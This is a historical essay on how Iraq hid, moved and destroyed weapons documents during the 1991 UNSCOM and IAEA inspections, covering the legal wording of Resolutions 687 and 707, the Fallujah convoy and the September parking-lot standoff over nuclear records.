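# How Iraq hid, moved and destroyed weapons documents during the UNSCOM inspections

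## What Iraq had to declare, keep and hand over

Between 1991 and 1998, inspectors from the United Nations and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civilian nuclear material around the world, tried to establish what nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles Iraq had built. Iraq had agreed to give them all up as a condition of the ceasefire that ended the Gulf War, but its officials hid, moved and destroyed many of the documents showing what weapons it had made and what had become of them. This history matters for any agreement whose inspectors rely on records held by the party they inspect, including, probably, an international agreement on artificial intelligence.

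### The ceasefire and the two inspectorates

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the UN Security Council imposed a trade embargo within days. A coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out in February 1991. On 3 April the Council set the terms of a formal ceasefire in *Resolution 687* (1991). The vote was twelve to one, with Cuba against and Ecuador and Yemen abstaining. Iraq accepted the terms on 6 April, and on 11 April the Council's president wrote to Iraq's ambassador that the ceasefire was in effect.

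Section C of the resolution, on disarmament, required Iraq to accept the destruction or removal, under international supervision, of its chemical and biological weapons and of every ballistic missile with a range above 150 kilometres. Iraq also had to renounce nuclear weapons and put any material usable in them under the IAEA's control. The ban on buying Iraqi goods, which in practice meant oil, had no end date. Under paragraph 22, it would lapse once the Council had approved a compensation scheme for the war and had agreed that Iraq had completed everything in the disarmament paragraphs.

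So Iraq had much to gain from a finding that it had disarmed. It could obtain that finding by giving the inspectors a full account, or a partial one that they believed. A partial account could work only while the inspectors lacked the documents to check it.

The Council divided the inspections between two bodies. A new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, led by the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, took the chemical, biological and missile programmes. The IAEA took the nuclear programme with help from UNSCOM, which also had the job of choosing undeclared nuclear sites to inspect. No international inspection system existed in 1991 for any of UNSCOM's three fields, according to UNMOVIC's *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007), a history by UNSCOM's successor, and in its first months UNSCOM's headquarters had no more than a dozen officers and experts. At the IAEA, director general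 Hans Blix set up an Action Team on 15 April, with Maurizio Zifferero as leader, three senior professionals and two clerks, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992) by Leslie Thorne, a team member who led its fifth inspection. Both bodies borrowed specialists, aircraft and aerial photographs from governments.

### The declaration and the May letters

Iraq first had to declare the "locations, amounts and types" of all the banned items within fifteen days of the resolution. These included weapons, stocks of agent, components, and facilities for research, development, support and manufacture, all of them physical things. The words "record" and "document" do not appear in section C. Iraq therefore had to declare a weapons factory, but the Council had not expressly told it to list or keep the factory's drawings, purchase orders or production logs.

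Iraq's declarations were inaccurate. On 18 April it denied having any material usable in nuclear weapons, and on 27 April it admitted having some nuclear material and facilities beyond those the IAEA already knew about. Although Iraq had biological weapons, it declared none, according to UNSCOM figures published by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008).

The inspectors' legal rights came from an exchange of letters, which the United Nations (1991) printed in its *Juridical Yearbook*. Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar proposed the terms on 6 May, and Iraq's foreign minister, Ahmed Hussein, agreed to them on 17 May, three days after the first nuclear inspection began. Inspectors could travel anywhere in Iraq without advance notice, enter any site above or below ground, visit any number of sites at once, interview people, take photographs and send samples abroad. The head of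 UNSCOM or of the IAEA had to tell Iraq that an inspection was starting and identify the site. But the letters set no minimum notice period, which gave inspectors the legal basis for no-notice inspections, in which a team could drive up to a gate and name the site there.

The letters were more explicit about paper records than Resolution 687. Inspectors could "request, receive, examine and copy any record, data or information", and they could "examine, retain, move or photograph" any item relevant to their work. The letters therefore mentioned copying in connection with records, but keeping and moving in connection with items. They probably did allow a team to take original documents away, since a file is arguably an item too and "receive" would be an odd word if it never covered an original. But the wording left room for dispute, and whether inspectors could leave with documents became the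 subject of a four-day standoff that September.

The letters place no duty on Iraq to keep a record until an inspector asks for it, and give inspectors no right to stop people or vehicles from leaving a site.

### Reading Resolution 707

By midsummer the inspectors had met both gaps. In June they had photographed a convoy of trucks carrying undeclared nuclear equipment away from a military compound while Iraqi guards were refusing them entry. On 15 August 1991 the Council responded, unanimously, with the UN Security Council's *Resolution 707* (1991). It found Iraq in material breach of the ceasefire terms and made nine demands. Four of them bear on documents, and the exact words matter. The full text went out the same day on a news file under the title *UN Demands Full Iraqi Disclosure of Weapons Programs* (1991):

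- Clause (i) requires "full, final and complete disclosure" of the weapons programmes, including holdings, components, production facilities and locations.
- Clause (ii) requires Iraq to let the inspectors see, at once and without conditions, whatever "areas, facilities, equipment, records and means of transportation" they choose.
- Clause (iii) requires Iraq to stop "any attempt to conceal, or any movement or destruction of any material or equipment" connected with the programmes, "without notification to and prior consent of the Special Commission".
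- Clause (ix) requires full and prompt answers to the inspectors' questions.

The resolution mentions records only once, in the access clause. Clause (iii) is the only one that restricts moving or destroying things, and it applies to material and equipment. The summary in the UN Digital Library's catalogue makes the same division.

Clause (iii) arguably covers documents anyway. "Material" can mean written material in ordinary English. The phrase "any attempt to conceal" can also be read without an object, and it would then cover hiding records as well as equipment. The resolution's purpose supports the same reading, since a right of access to records is of little use if Iraq may burn them before inspectors arrive.

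The wording suggests that "material" did not include records. One clause earlier, the drafters had listed records separately from equipment, so they could have named records here too. Next to "equipment", in a text about nuclear programmes, "material" most naturally means substances such as uranium and chemicals. The Council also distinguished documents from materials later. On 24 September 1991 its president stated that UNSCOM was the sole judge of which "documents, sites or materials" were subject to inspection, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*. That statement strengthened the inspectors' position on what they could see, but did not add to what Iraq had to keep.

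UNSCOM later also argued, in a briefing to the Security Council, that some documents were themselves prohibited items because they contained instructions for making chemical weapons. The briefing appears in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Documents* (2008). If so, Iraq had to surrender these documents just as it had to surrender a warhead. The argument is reasonable for a production manual, but it does not cover a payroll, a shipping invoice or an order to blow up a missile. Inspectors often need such papers to count weapons.

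On balance, Resolution 707 expressly required Iraq to preserve hardware but at best implied the same duty for documents. The strongest basis for the implied duty is the ban on concealment read together with the demand for full disclosure. The Council may not have left documents out deliberately. It was acting seven weeks after the convoy, and clause (iii) seems to have been written with the convoy's trucks in mind.

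If Iraq has a duty to preserve records, burning a file is a breach in itself, and the ash is evidence of it. If inspectors have only a right of access, they must show that the file existed and that Iraq withheld it, which is hard to do without the file. According to Thorne's account, when the first nuclear team reached the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad in May 1991, it found signs of burned records inside and outside the buildings. That looked suspicious, but no provision then in force listed records among the things Iraq had to preserve.

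Clause (iii) also came with a procedure for moving equipment, but there was no equivalent for documents. Iraq had to notify UNSCOM and get its consent before moving equipment, so if it had complied, its requests would have shown what it had moved and where.

The clause was also weakened by its timing, because it came more than four months after the ceasefire, too late for the secret destruction of weapons that Iraq carried out that summer. The delay mattered less for weapons than for documents, because Resolution 687 had already required that weapons be destroyed under supervision, while documents had no such earlier protection. Iraq was also slow to accept the new resolution. On 23 September the Council's president was still complaining that Iraq had not accepted it unconditionally, and the Council did not treat an Iraqi letter as acceptance until the next day.

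### The right to seal a site

Another weakness of an access right is that people can take things out the back door while inspectors argue at the front. The remedy was the embargo right, which Jay Davis and David Kay define in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) as the power to keep anyone or anything from entering or leaving a site while inspectors were at work there. Davis, a physicist, served on two of the IAEA's teams, and Kay led three.

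They write that the teams held this right without limit "in theory". Its legal basis is less clear than they make it sound. Clause (ii) gave inspectors a right to inspect vehicles, but nothing in Resolution 687, the May letters or Resolution 707 expressly let them halt traffic. One can argue that the right to unimpeded access implied this power, because emptying a building impedes access to it. After 15 August, the ban on moving equipment strengthened that argument.

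A clearer clause might not have changed much in practice. A team had between 25 and 45 members, and on the early missions about half of them were doctors, interpreters, radio operators and bomb-disposal staff, which left fewer people to watch the several exits of a large compound. The teams had no armed UN escort, so an inspector who parked a car across an exit was relying on Iraqi drivers to stop. (Thorne reports that the first nuclear team did bring some armed guards from New York, but as a precaution against civil disorder.) Davis and Kay write that the teams worked under the effective control of Iraqi security forces. The May letters had made Iraq responsible for the inspectors' safety, so the government that could block a team was also in charge of protecting it.

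Instead of force, the inspectors relied on negotiation on the spot, backing from the Security Council in New York, and what Davis and Kay call "carefully considered risk-taking at crucial moments". The Council could threaten Iraq with serious consequences, but this took days, while a truck could drive away within minutes. In practice, the embargo right was most useful for producing evidence. If Iraqi vehicles broke an embargo in view of a camera, the inspectors could prove obstruction even when they had lost the cargo.

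The Security Council did not spell out this power until November 2002, in Resolution 1441. The Arms Control Association's *Disarming Saddam* records that the resolution let inspectors prohibit the movement of vehicles and aircraft around a site. The text, reproduced in the University of Texas at Austin's *The Politics of Oil*, allows them to declare exclusion zones "so that nothing is changed in or taken out of a site". Because this wording covers everything at a site, including paper, it avoids the old problem of what counts as material, but the protection applies only once inspectors declare the zone.

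### What documents could show

Although the aim was to get rid of weapons, inspectors sought documents partly because there was often little else left to examine. At Tuwaitha, bombing had hit every important building, and Iraqi crews had then stripped out the equipment, wrecked some buildings further and scattered rubble to cover the traces. Iraq said Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, was a transformer factory, but its electricity supply was far too large for one, which helped to identify it as a uranium enrichment plant. Such physical evidence could hint at what a building was for, but revealed much less about how far the work had got. Davis and Kay report that inspectors could not determine how much Iraq had done on chemical enrichment of uranium because Iraq had completely destroyed the laboratory.

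Documents could fill that gap. A progress report shows which parts of a bomb design the scientists had worked out. Organisation charts and payrolls show how much the state was spending and who worked on the programme, and so whom to interview. Contracts identify foreign suppliers. Iraq's nuclear programme, with an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, could hardly have run without producing such papers in bulk. Tarmiya even had a computerised inventory with bar codes for ordering spare parts.

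UNSCOM sought documents to understand how Iraq had conceived, produced and in some cases destroyed its weapons. It told the Security Council in its briefing that finding them was "not an aim per se". It rated commercial papers among the most useful it had obtained, since a contract shows what came into the country and therefore what Iraq had to account for.

That last use is the basis of a material balance, an account that matches everything made or imported with everything used, destroyed or still held. As a sum:

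imported + produced = used + destroyed + still held + unaccounted for

Suppose contracts show that Iraq bought 100 missile engines (the figures here are invented). Inspectors count 25 in a warehouse and watch Iraq crush 10, and army firing records account for another 60. The remaining five might be a hidden stock, a clerical error or a few test failures that nobody wrote down. Without the firing records, the number unaccounted for would rise from 5 to 65, even if Iraq had fired the same number of missiles.

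Inspectors could look outside Iraq for records of imports, because every contract had a foreign party who may have kept a copy. For anything Iraq had used up or destroyed by itself, nearly all the records were Iraqi. UNSCOM therefore pressed for documents such as the Ministry of Defence's orders to destroy weapons, which would have supported Iraq's claim that the weapons were gone. When such records were missing, the unexplained remainder grew whether or not Iraq was hiding anything, and under paragraph 22 Iraq needed the Council to be satisfied.

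## Orders to hide the programme and the truck convoys of June 1991

Iraq seems to have begun hiding its nuclear weapons programme before it formally agreed to give the programme up. The evidence is a document dated 4 April 1991, one day after the Security Council adopted Resolution 687 and two days before Iraq accepted it. Inspectors first saw this document in August 1995, in a cache of papers at a chicken farm. In 1991 they had to infer what Iraq was hiding from the traces left behind, and they got their first firm proof that June by photographing a convoy of trucks.

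### The order to Al Atheer

In one document, a "high-level Committee" told the Al Atheer plant, where Iraq designed nuclear weapons and meant to build them, how to disguise its work. Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who then headed UNSCOM, presented this evidence to the Security Council in June 1998. An unofficial version of his briefing circulated as *Amb. Richard Butler's Presentation to the UN Security Council* (1998), and the part on hiding weapons appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Concealment* (2008).

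UNSCOM stressed that the instructions came from a committee, not from one man. This mattered in 1998 because Iraq was blaming individuals, above all Hussein Kamel, who had run its military industry until he defected in August 1995. The day before Butler's briefing began, Iraq put its own case to Council members in Al-Sahaf, Al-Saadi and al-Qaysi's *Presentation of the Delegation of the Republic of Iraq* (1998). The *Presentation* claims that the government learned only from the defection that Kamel and "other individuals" had been withholding documents and materials.

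That account is hard to reconcile with a committee order sent to a weapons plant in the first days of the ceasefire. The order is good evidence that hiding the programme was official policy at the start. It is weaker evidence about who ran the hiding later, which UNSCOM also needed to establish. Butler's briefing summarises the order in a few lines and does not name the committee's members, so Kamel could have been one of them. An instruction from April 1991 also cannot show who was keeping papers in 1995.

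### Equipment buried and dug up near Tuwaitha

Besides the signs of burning at Tuwaitha, the first nuclear team found in May 1991 that almost all the site's documents and records were missing, according to the IAEA's *Rapport global sur les deux premières inspections des capacités nucléaires de l'Iraq* (1991). The inspectors left with suspicions about several buildings but no proof.

The inspectors' lead came from American satellite photographs, as David Kay, who took part in the next inspection, recalled in a UN oral history interview (Kay and Sutterlin, *Interview with David Kay*, 2000). Just before the May visit, analysts had noticed Iraqi crews burying a large amount of material beside Tuwaitha. They assumed the crews were clearing up after the bombing and did not tell the inspectors. As the team was leaving the country, the crews started digging the material up again. The analyst looking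 at those pictures happened to have studied another bombed site, which nobody had identified as nuclear, and remembered seeing the same odd shapes there.

The shapes were large discs, parts of magnets for enriching uranium. In electromagnetic isotope separation, a machine called a calutron sends a beam of uranium ions through a strong magnetic field. The ions of uranium-238 are slightly heavier than those of uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs, so they follow a wider curve and the two kinds can be collected separately. The United States had used calutrons in its wartime bomb programme and then dropped them for a more efficient method. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the physicist who headed Iraq's programme, knew that nobody would be looking for a technique so long out of use, according to Kay and Sutterlin.

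The separation equipment was hard to hide because its largest magnet parts measured 4.5 metres. Davis and Kay report that in May and early June, Iraqi crews repeatedly buried, uncovered and moved such parts near Tuwaitha and near the Tarmiya plant. Observers counted more than 20 of them on trucks, and another 50 to 80 trucks carrying boxed equipment under tarpaulins. Around the same time, an Iraqi defector said he had worked as an electrical engineer on a huge separation project.

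Between the first and second inspections, Iraqi crews also levelled two buildings at Tuwaitha, numbers 80 and 85, and cleared the ground with what the IAEA called inexplicable care. Building 80 had an electricity supply of 7.4 megawatts, far too much for its size and declared use. At Al Hamath, a workshop site just outside the Tuwaitha perimeter, the second team found two halls that were undamaged by the war but had been stripped to the walls, with parts of the concrete floor taken up. An Iraqi officer first told the inspectors that the site was for truck maintenance, and Iraq later called it a machine shop. One of the two overhead cranes was strongly magnetised, and the team concluded that Iraq had tested magnets there.

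Such thorough clearing destroyed evidence of what had gone on inside a building, but it also helped the inspectors identify which buildings mattered. It did not reveal where the equipment was, and finding it was the second team's job.

### Abu Ghraib, 23 to 26 June

The second inspection began on 22 June, led by Maurizio Zifferero, the head of the Action Team, with Kay as his deputy. The inspectors had wanted to show Iraqi officials the satellite photographs and demand to see the objects in them, but Washington refused to release the pictures. Kay had heard second-hand that President George H. W. Bush made the decision himself. Without the photographs to contradict them, Iraqi officials said at a late-night meeting in Baghdad that they knew of no such objects and told the inspectors to show them what they meant.

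Blix, the head of the IAEA, had told his inspectors to give Iraq at least 24 hours' notice of each site, and 48 if possible, according to Kay and Sutterlin. The May letters did not require this. It was the IAEA's habit from decades of inspecting declared reactors, where its method did not involve surprise. The team sometimes gave less than 24 hours, and Davis and Kay put the notice before the failed attempts in June at six hours or more.

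According to Kay, the Iraqi escorts first drove the team to the wrong place and insisted it was the right one, until an inspector took out a satellite positioning receiver, then still rare. They refused entry to the site the team had named, saying that senior officials lived there, and then to a military camp next to it, for which they wanted 24 hours' notice. Meanwhile, the Iraqis had moved the equipment to another camp across the road. Guards kept the inspectors out of that camp too, but the inspectors could hear heavy machinery working inside.

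While most of the team stood at the gate, Kay and two colleagues drove along the perimeter, climbed onto the roof of their Land Rover and took photographs over the fence. They then talked their way into a neighbouring base and took more from the top of a building, until security men arrived after about ten minutes. In 2000 Kay recalled that the objects had the same shapes as those in the satellite pictures, but Davis and Kay, writing a year after the event, mention only "boxed material" at Abu Ghraib. The earlier account is probably more reliable, and photographs of boxes would have proved little.

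Iraq turned the team away on 23 June and again on 25 June. It opened the site on 26 June, after protests from the United Nations, and the inspectors found it empty.

The UN Security Council met in New York that evening, and its *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Nine Hundred and Ninety-Fifth Meeting* (1991) contains the speeches. The American delegate reported that the inspectors at one point had to step aside to let heavy moving equipment into the site they were waiting to enter. France complained that Iraq had gained four days in which it could have removed traces of forbidden work.

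Iraq's ambassador blamed circumstances. He said the request had come during the Feast of the Sacrifice, a major Muslim holiday, the war had wrecked the telephones, and the officer in charge of the Ministry of Defence site had no instructions to admit anyone. Some of this was surely true, and an officer without orders might well have kept foreigners out of a base, but the British delegate pointed out that the holiday had not slowed the crews clearing the site. The ambassador also argued that if Iraq had wanted to hide things, it would have started sooner than 80 days after Resolution 687. But satellites had by then been recording the burials for weeks, and the Al Atheer document now shows that the instructions went back to April.

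Advance notice contributed substantially to the team's failure but was not the only cause. It gave officials time to choose a false destination, prepare excuses and shift the equipment from one camp to the next. But on 23 June the equipment was still inside the camp, close enough for the team to hear. Iraq was able to remove it because it refused the team entry at the gate and then had three days to act.

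### Fallujah, 28 June

After the failure, Blix recalled Zifferero and part of the team, leaving Kay in charge of five or six people. Kay had concluded that inspectors who announced a site the day before would find it either empty or closed. The hotel rooms were bugged, so the group discussed what to do while walking beside noisy roads. Some wanted to try a surprise inspection at once, and others wanted to leave and report that Iraq was obstructing them.

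American intelligence had by now found the equipment again, in a military transport compound at Fallujah, west of Baghdad. The compound was about two and a half kilometres beyond the places the team had been trying to inspect all week. When the Iraqi escorts asked that evening where the team was going the next day, Kay replied that it was going "toward" a base it had already visited. He was counting on the escorts, who spoke English as a second language, to miss the difference between "toward" and "to".

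The next morning the escorts drove in front as usual, but they did not know where to stop. Kay had only a coded description of the site, which placed the landmarks on the wrong side of the highway. His driver overshot the gate by about 300 metres, crossed the grass between the carriageways and stopped at the entrance. The escorts and the bus with the other inspectors were still heading down the road.

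The guards refused entry, as guards had at Abu Ghraib. Kay set up a satellite telephone and threatened to call the Security Council. As a compromise, the base commander offered to let some of the inspectors climb the water tower inside the fence and see for themselves that there was nothing there. According to Kay and Sutterlin, he probably did not know what the security services had parked on his base. Ninety seconds into the inspectors' video recording, dust began to rise at the far end of the compound, where trucks were leaving by a rear exit. The analysts had assured Kay that the base had no rear exit, because this one was too small to show up in their photographs.

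Kay tried to use the embargo right by asking the Iraqis to keep everything where it was, but they ignored him. He then split his small team and sent a few inspectors after the trucks. They drove some 30 kilometres around the compound, partly through village markets, before reaching a motorway and catching up with the convoy. Thorne describes vehicles that had stalled in the rush, unsecured loading ramps, and equipment lying only half covered or in plain view. The inspectors photographed it in detail.

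The trucks carried uranium-enrichment equipment, including the calutrons' large iron magnets. Most of it came from Tarmiya, where eight calutrons had been running when the bombing began and Iraq was assembling another 17. In 1992 Davis and Kay put the convoy at about 100 trucks. In 2000 Kay spoke of more than 85 vehicles, which is consistent with the earlier figure.

Iraqi soldiers opened fire during the chase. The UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1991), issued the same day, reports that they fired small arms into the air. Rolf Ekeus, the head of UNSCOM, told reporters the same and added that Iraqis had tried to seize the cameras, according to the Wireless File's *U.N. to Send Special Mission to Baghdad* (1991). Davis and Kay write instead that the photographers "were fired upon". Plain-clothes security men then stopped and searched the photographers,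 but the inspectors kept the film.

Davis and Kay believed this was the first no-notice inspection in the history of on-site inspection. Iraq still refused the team entry at Fallujah, as it had at Abu Ghraib, and removed the equipment from both sites. But at Fallujah the crews had minutes rather than days to clear the compound, and they had to do it in daylight with the inspectors already there.

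Arriving by surprise also had drawbacks. For some minutes Kay's group stood at the gate of a military base without its escorts, who were its only protection, or most of its members. Five or six people could not have watched all the exits even if they had known about them. When the shooting started, Kay telephoned Ekeus rather than Blix, his own superior, because Ekeus reported to the Security Council and Kay thought only the Council could protect the team.

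### From the photographs to the July declaration

On 28 June the Council condemned Iraq's conduct and sent Ekeus, Blix and a UN under-secretary-general, Yasushi Akashi, to Baghdad. Their report, forwarded in Pérez de Cuéllar's *Lettre datée du 4 juillet 1991*, describes Iraq's continued denials. Iraq invited the inspectors back to Fallujah on 1 and 2 July to examine what it presented as the convoy. The trucks and their loads were different, and the team spent two days establishing that the photographed items were not there. Iraqi officials said the atomic energy commission had given some equipment to the army, partly for destruction and partly for use in civilian rebuilding. They showed Blix some wreckage, but its most important pieces came from nuclear research and had no bearing on making material for weapons. The commission's chairman said Iraq did not have an enrichment programme and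 had never had one.

On 7 July, four days after the visitors left Baghdad, Iraq declared an enrichment programme. Iraq admitted substantial work on electromagnetic separation and lesser efforts with centrifuges and chemical methods, according to the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991). The declaration also mentioned small experiments in separating plutonium. Iraq supplied lists of equipment and its locations, and the next inspection team went to find it. Most of it was buried at scattered sites in the desert. Soldiers had tried to blow up some of the magnets, but the iron was too thick. The declaration also revealed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that Iraq had never reported. On 18 July the IAEA's board found Iraq in breach of its safeguards agreement, the treaty that obliged it to report such material.

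The photographs of the departing trucks ruled out Iraq's story that there had never been anything to see, which the empty compound could not do alone. They showed that the Iraqi army had particular objects on a particular day, two months after Iraq had told the IAEA what it possessed. From then on Iraq had to explain where the objects had gone, and its substitute convoy made matters worse because anyone could compare its loads with the pictures.

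Much of Iraq's electrical equipment had innocent uses, and the IAEA conceded that no single item the team had found in warehouses and on other trucks proved anything. But in the convoy, inspectors had photographed coils, magnet poles and vacuum chambers together, which are roughly the parts of a calutron. They already knew of a plant at Tarmiya with the power supply to run such machines in large numbers. The pictures belonged to the United Nations, so the inspectors could show them to anyone, including the Iraqis, which Washington had not allowed them to do with the satellite images.

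Iraq was under other pressure besides the photographs. It still needed the Council to lift the trade embargo, and the Council had warned of serious consequences if the obstruction went on. Thorne also mentions a Council deadline, although the only one in his chronology fell later, on 25 July. The three visitors had also offered Iraq a way to change its story without admitting a lie. They said that if Iraq had read Resolution 687 as excluding research and enrichment equipment, it could submit a supplementary declaration covering items such as centrifuges and calutrons.

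The order of events is the best evidence that the photographs persuaded Iraq to declare its nuclear programme. Iraq later admitted that it set up a committee under Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, on 30 June to decide what to do about the weapons and material it had kept back, and the decision to declare the programme followed on 7 July. Records of those discussions could settle the matter. In 1998 UNSCOM was still asking for the committee's minutes and the army's situation reports on Abu Ghraib and Fallujah, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Iraq replied that no such papers existed.

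The dispute also changed the rules on notice. Iraqi ministers complained to the three visitors that the team had not warned them properly. According to Pérez de Cuéllar, the ministers were told that inspectors would give appropriate notice but had the right to inspect movable objects with little or no notice, and could come at any time if a warning might defeat the purpose of the visit. Iraq also promised to let inspectors stop and search moving vehicles.

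The same reasoning applied even more strongly to documents, which are far easier to move than magnets. Hiding a calutron takes a crew with tank transporters and an open road, and explosives may not be enough to destroy it. One person can take away the contents of a filing cabinet by car, or burn them in an afternoon.

By the end of July the inspectors badly needed documents. Iraq had admitted to enriching uranium but still said it had complied with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it had declared no work on a bomb. Designing a bomb takes calculations, drawings and small experiments, and a satellite is unlikely to spot evidence of these being moved by truck. The IAEA's fourth team visited Al Atheer that summer, but Iraq did not admit until 21 October that it had built the plant for the weapons programme. By then inspectors had repeated the method they used at Fallujah, arriving without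 warning at two office buildings in Baghdad to look for files.

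## The parking-lot standoff over nuclear documents, September 1991

David Kay led the sixth nuclear inspection, from 22 to 30 September 1991, to search for documents. He had a team of 44, compared with five or six at Fallujah. In two days they found reports on the design of an atomic bomb in one Baghdad building and the bomb programme's staff records in another. Iraqi officials took back the design reports and returned only some of them. The inspectors then spent four nights in a car park because they refused to give up the staff records.

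### How the files came to be in central Baghdad

Iraq ran its bomb programme under the cover name Petrochemical Project 3, or PC-3. Its staff had been moving the records since the inspections began, and Davis and Kay write that this had worked at all the research and production sites, where the teams found almost no paper. In a 1999 interview for FRONTLINE's *Spying on Saddam*, Kay recalled that from July the inspectors had evidence from a defector that Iraq was gathering its nuclear documents in one place, and some evidence of where. This was risky for Iraq, because anyone who learned the location could find a large part of them at once.

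One of the suspected buildings stood across the street from hotels the inspectors had used for months. During a mission in July, Kay jogged around the building every morning to see how closely the Iraqis were watching it. He said that the security men thought running was a silly American habit, and that he could lose them by going the wrong way down one-way streets. By early September, he and his colleagues were convinced they knew where the documents were.

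Iraqi officials were expecting the inspectors. According to Kay, his team found an order, written two weeks before the inspection, that named him as the team's leader and told the building's security chief to clear out all sensitive documents. The security chief had written at the bottom that he could not do it in the time. If Kay remembered the date correctly, the order came more than three weeks after the Security Council had told Iraq, in Resolution 707, to stop "any attempt to conceal" its weapons programmes.

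The stories of the jogging and the order come from Kay's memory eight years later, and he did not say which of the two buildings the order came from. Other accounts support the outline. Thorne, writing within months of the event, reports that intelligence sources led the team to two buildings that Iraq had secretly used for the weapons project, and that "a security lapse" had left a large number of documents inside. *UN Inspection Team Hails Compromise From Iraqi Leadership*, published in The Christian Science Monitor the week of the standoff, reports that the archive in the first building was there only temporarily. If the inspectors caught PC-3 halfway through another move, that would explain both the lapse and the security chief's reply.

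### The first building, 23 September

The inspectors arrived at dawn on Monday at a building next to the Al-Rashid Hotel. Iraq's foreign minister, Ahmed Hussein, complained in a letter of protest to the UN, *Carta de fecha 2 de octubre de 1991 dirigida al Secretario General* (1991), that the team came two hours before the official time, that some members climbed the walls before their Iraqi escort arrived, and that they forced doors and broke locks. Their early entry also helps to explain why the files were still there. The people who worked with them had not yet come in, whereas at Fallujah trucks had started to leave while guards argued at the gate.

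Davis and Kay call the building a design centre. The team found reports there on calculations for a bomb and experiments with some of its parts. Inspectors photographed the papers until Iraqi officials expelled them. The officials at first refused to hand over the papers, then promised to deliver all of them to the team's hotel across town.

Iraqi officials brought many of the papers that night, but the inspectors found that important pieces were missing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Deploys Missiles as Iraq Again Detains U.N. Inspectors*. Neither newspaper identified the missing papers. The inspectors could presumably tell because they had already gone through part of the archive with their cameras. They would still have the contents of any page they had photographed, but they might never learn about a missing page they had not reached before the officials threw them out.

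### The car park, 24 to 28 September

At dawn on Tuesday the team entered a compound near its hotel and next to the headquarters of Iraq's internal security service. The *Monitor* called it a small government records office, and the *Los Angeles Times* placed the team outside the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission. The IAEA (1991), in the chronology of a later inspection report, called it the headquarters of PC-3. All three descriptions could be right, since PC-3 belonged to the commission.

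The building held personnel and procurement records. After the previous night, the inspectors had decided not to leave without the papers. When they began copying, Iraqi officials ordered them out and demanded the documents and all their film and videotape. Kay recalled that the Iraqis forced the team out of the building. Some inspectors had hidden documents and computer hard disks in their clothing, and the team loaded papers into its vehicles. By three o'clock on Wednesday morning, the inspectors had been sitting in six cars and a bus for more than 14 hours, surrounded by 60 armed security men.

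The two sides disagreed about whether Iraq was detaining the inspectors. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, called it "a flagrant lie" that Iraq was holding the team against its will. He had a point, because by Kay's own account the Iraqis said the inspectors could go if they left the documents behind. A caption in the IAEA's *Photo Gallery 3, Inspection Findings 1991-1998* also describes the team as choosing to wait. But Iraq's ambassador to the UN, Abdul Amir Anbari, had said that Iraq would not free the inspectors until they surrendered the documents and tapes. In effect, Iraq was stopping the inspectors from taking the documents away, and they stayed because they would not leave without them.

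Aziz also said that Kay had "no right to take these documents and no right to photograph them". The May letters did give inspectors the right to photograph documents, but were less clear about whether they could take originals away. On the same day, the Security Council's president, the French ambassador Jean-Bernard Mérimée, demanded that Iraq let the team leave at once with "all the documents they deem appropriate".

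The team settled in with bottled water and American combat rations. Kay kept people busy writing reports they would have had to write anyway. Crowds demonstrated nearby, and Davis and Kay write that the government had organised them.

Late on Friday, Ekeus announced an agreement based on an Iraqi proposal. The guards pulled back from the car park, and at dawn on Saturday the inspectors drove to their hotel with the papers. (Thorne counts three days and nights, and Davis and Kay count four days. The blockade lasted from Tuesday until Friday night, and the team stayed until the next morning.) The agreement dealt separately with each kind of record:

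- For paper documents, the two sides would draw up a joint catalogue.
- For videotapes, the inspectors would make copies with Iraqi representatives present and give Iraq a set.
- For photographic film, the inspectors would develop it at their regional headquarters in Bahrain, record what it showed and inform Iraq.

Davis and Kay add that both sides could copy the documents. Ekeus called his concessions modest, which seems fair, since the inspectors left with everything they had refused to give up. But Iraq learned from the catalogue exactly what the inspectors now knew, and therefore what it could still safely deny.

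The press reports did not mention that the catalogue also made it harder for Iraq to disown the documents. In his letter of 2 October, Hussein wrote that Iraq would recognise only the papers whose numbers the head of the Iraqi team had sent to Kay in a letter on 23 September and those in an inventory dated 30 September, evidently the one the two sides had just completed. Iraq could call any other paper a forgery, but it had now acknowledged everything on those two lists as its own.

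Davis and Kay put the total at some 70,000 pages, which went to Vienna for translation and analysis. They do not say how many came from each building, so the total does not show how many were held in the car park. Their account also implies that the standoff did not protect the most incriminating documents. They place the bomb-design reports in the first building, on Monday, and the personnel and procurement records in the second. Thorne instead presents the main report on bomb design as the reward for the team's perseverance in the confrontation. Davis and Kay are probably the better authority, because Kay was there and they separate the two days. If they are right, the design reports survived even though the inspectors had lost control of the archive for several hours.

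### Why Iraq did not take the papers back

The guards would have had to drag foreigners out of their cars to recover the documents by force. Ekeus told reporters that the inspectors were sleeping on the papers so that nobody could remove them at night. Kay's team of 44 could take turns guarding several vehicles for four nights, which the handful of people he had in June could hardly have done.

Taking the papers was also becoming less useful to Iraq. The team had no fax machine, so members read some documents to headquarters over the telephone and photographed others. They cannot have covered more than a small part of the collection this way, but they could start with the most important pages.

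Kay set up a satellite telephone wherever his teams stopped, and by September the equipment had shrunk from two very large suitcases to about the size of a briefcase. Ekeus asked the team whether it would give interviews, and the members agreed because they saw publicity as their one lifeline. Broadcasters called from America, Japan and Australia. Kay later claimed that Iraq had considered disabling the telephone but worried about how the world would react if the team went off the air.

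Kay credited the team's release to the Security Council, which was united behind the inspections, rather than to publicity. He recalled that when he briefed its members privately afterwards, the first two to speak in support were Cuba and Yemen, neither of which had voted for Resolution 687. Iraq was already making concessions to the Council on other matters. On the first day of the standoff, it ended a separate dispute over the inspectors' helicopter flights by sending a letter that the Council treated as unconditional acceptance of Resolution 707.

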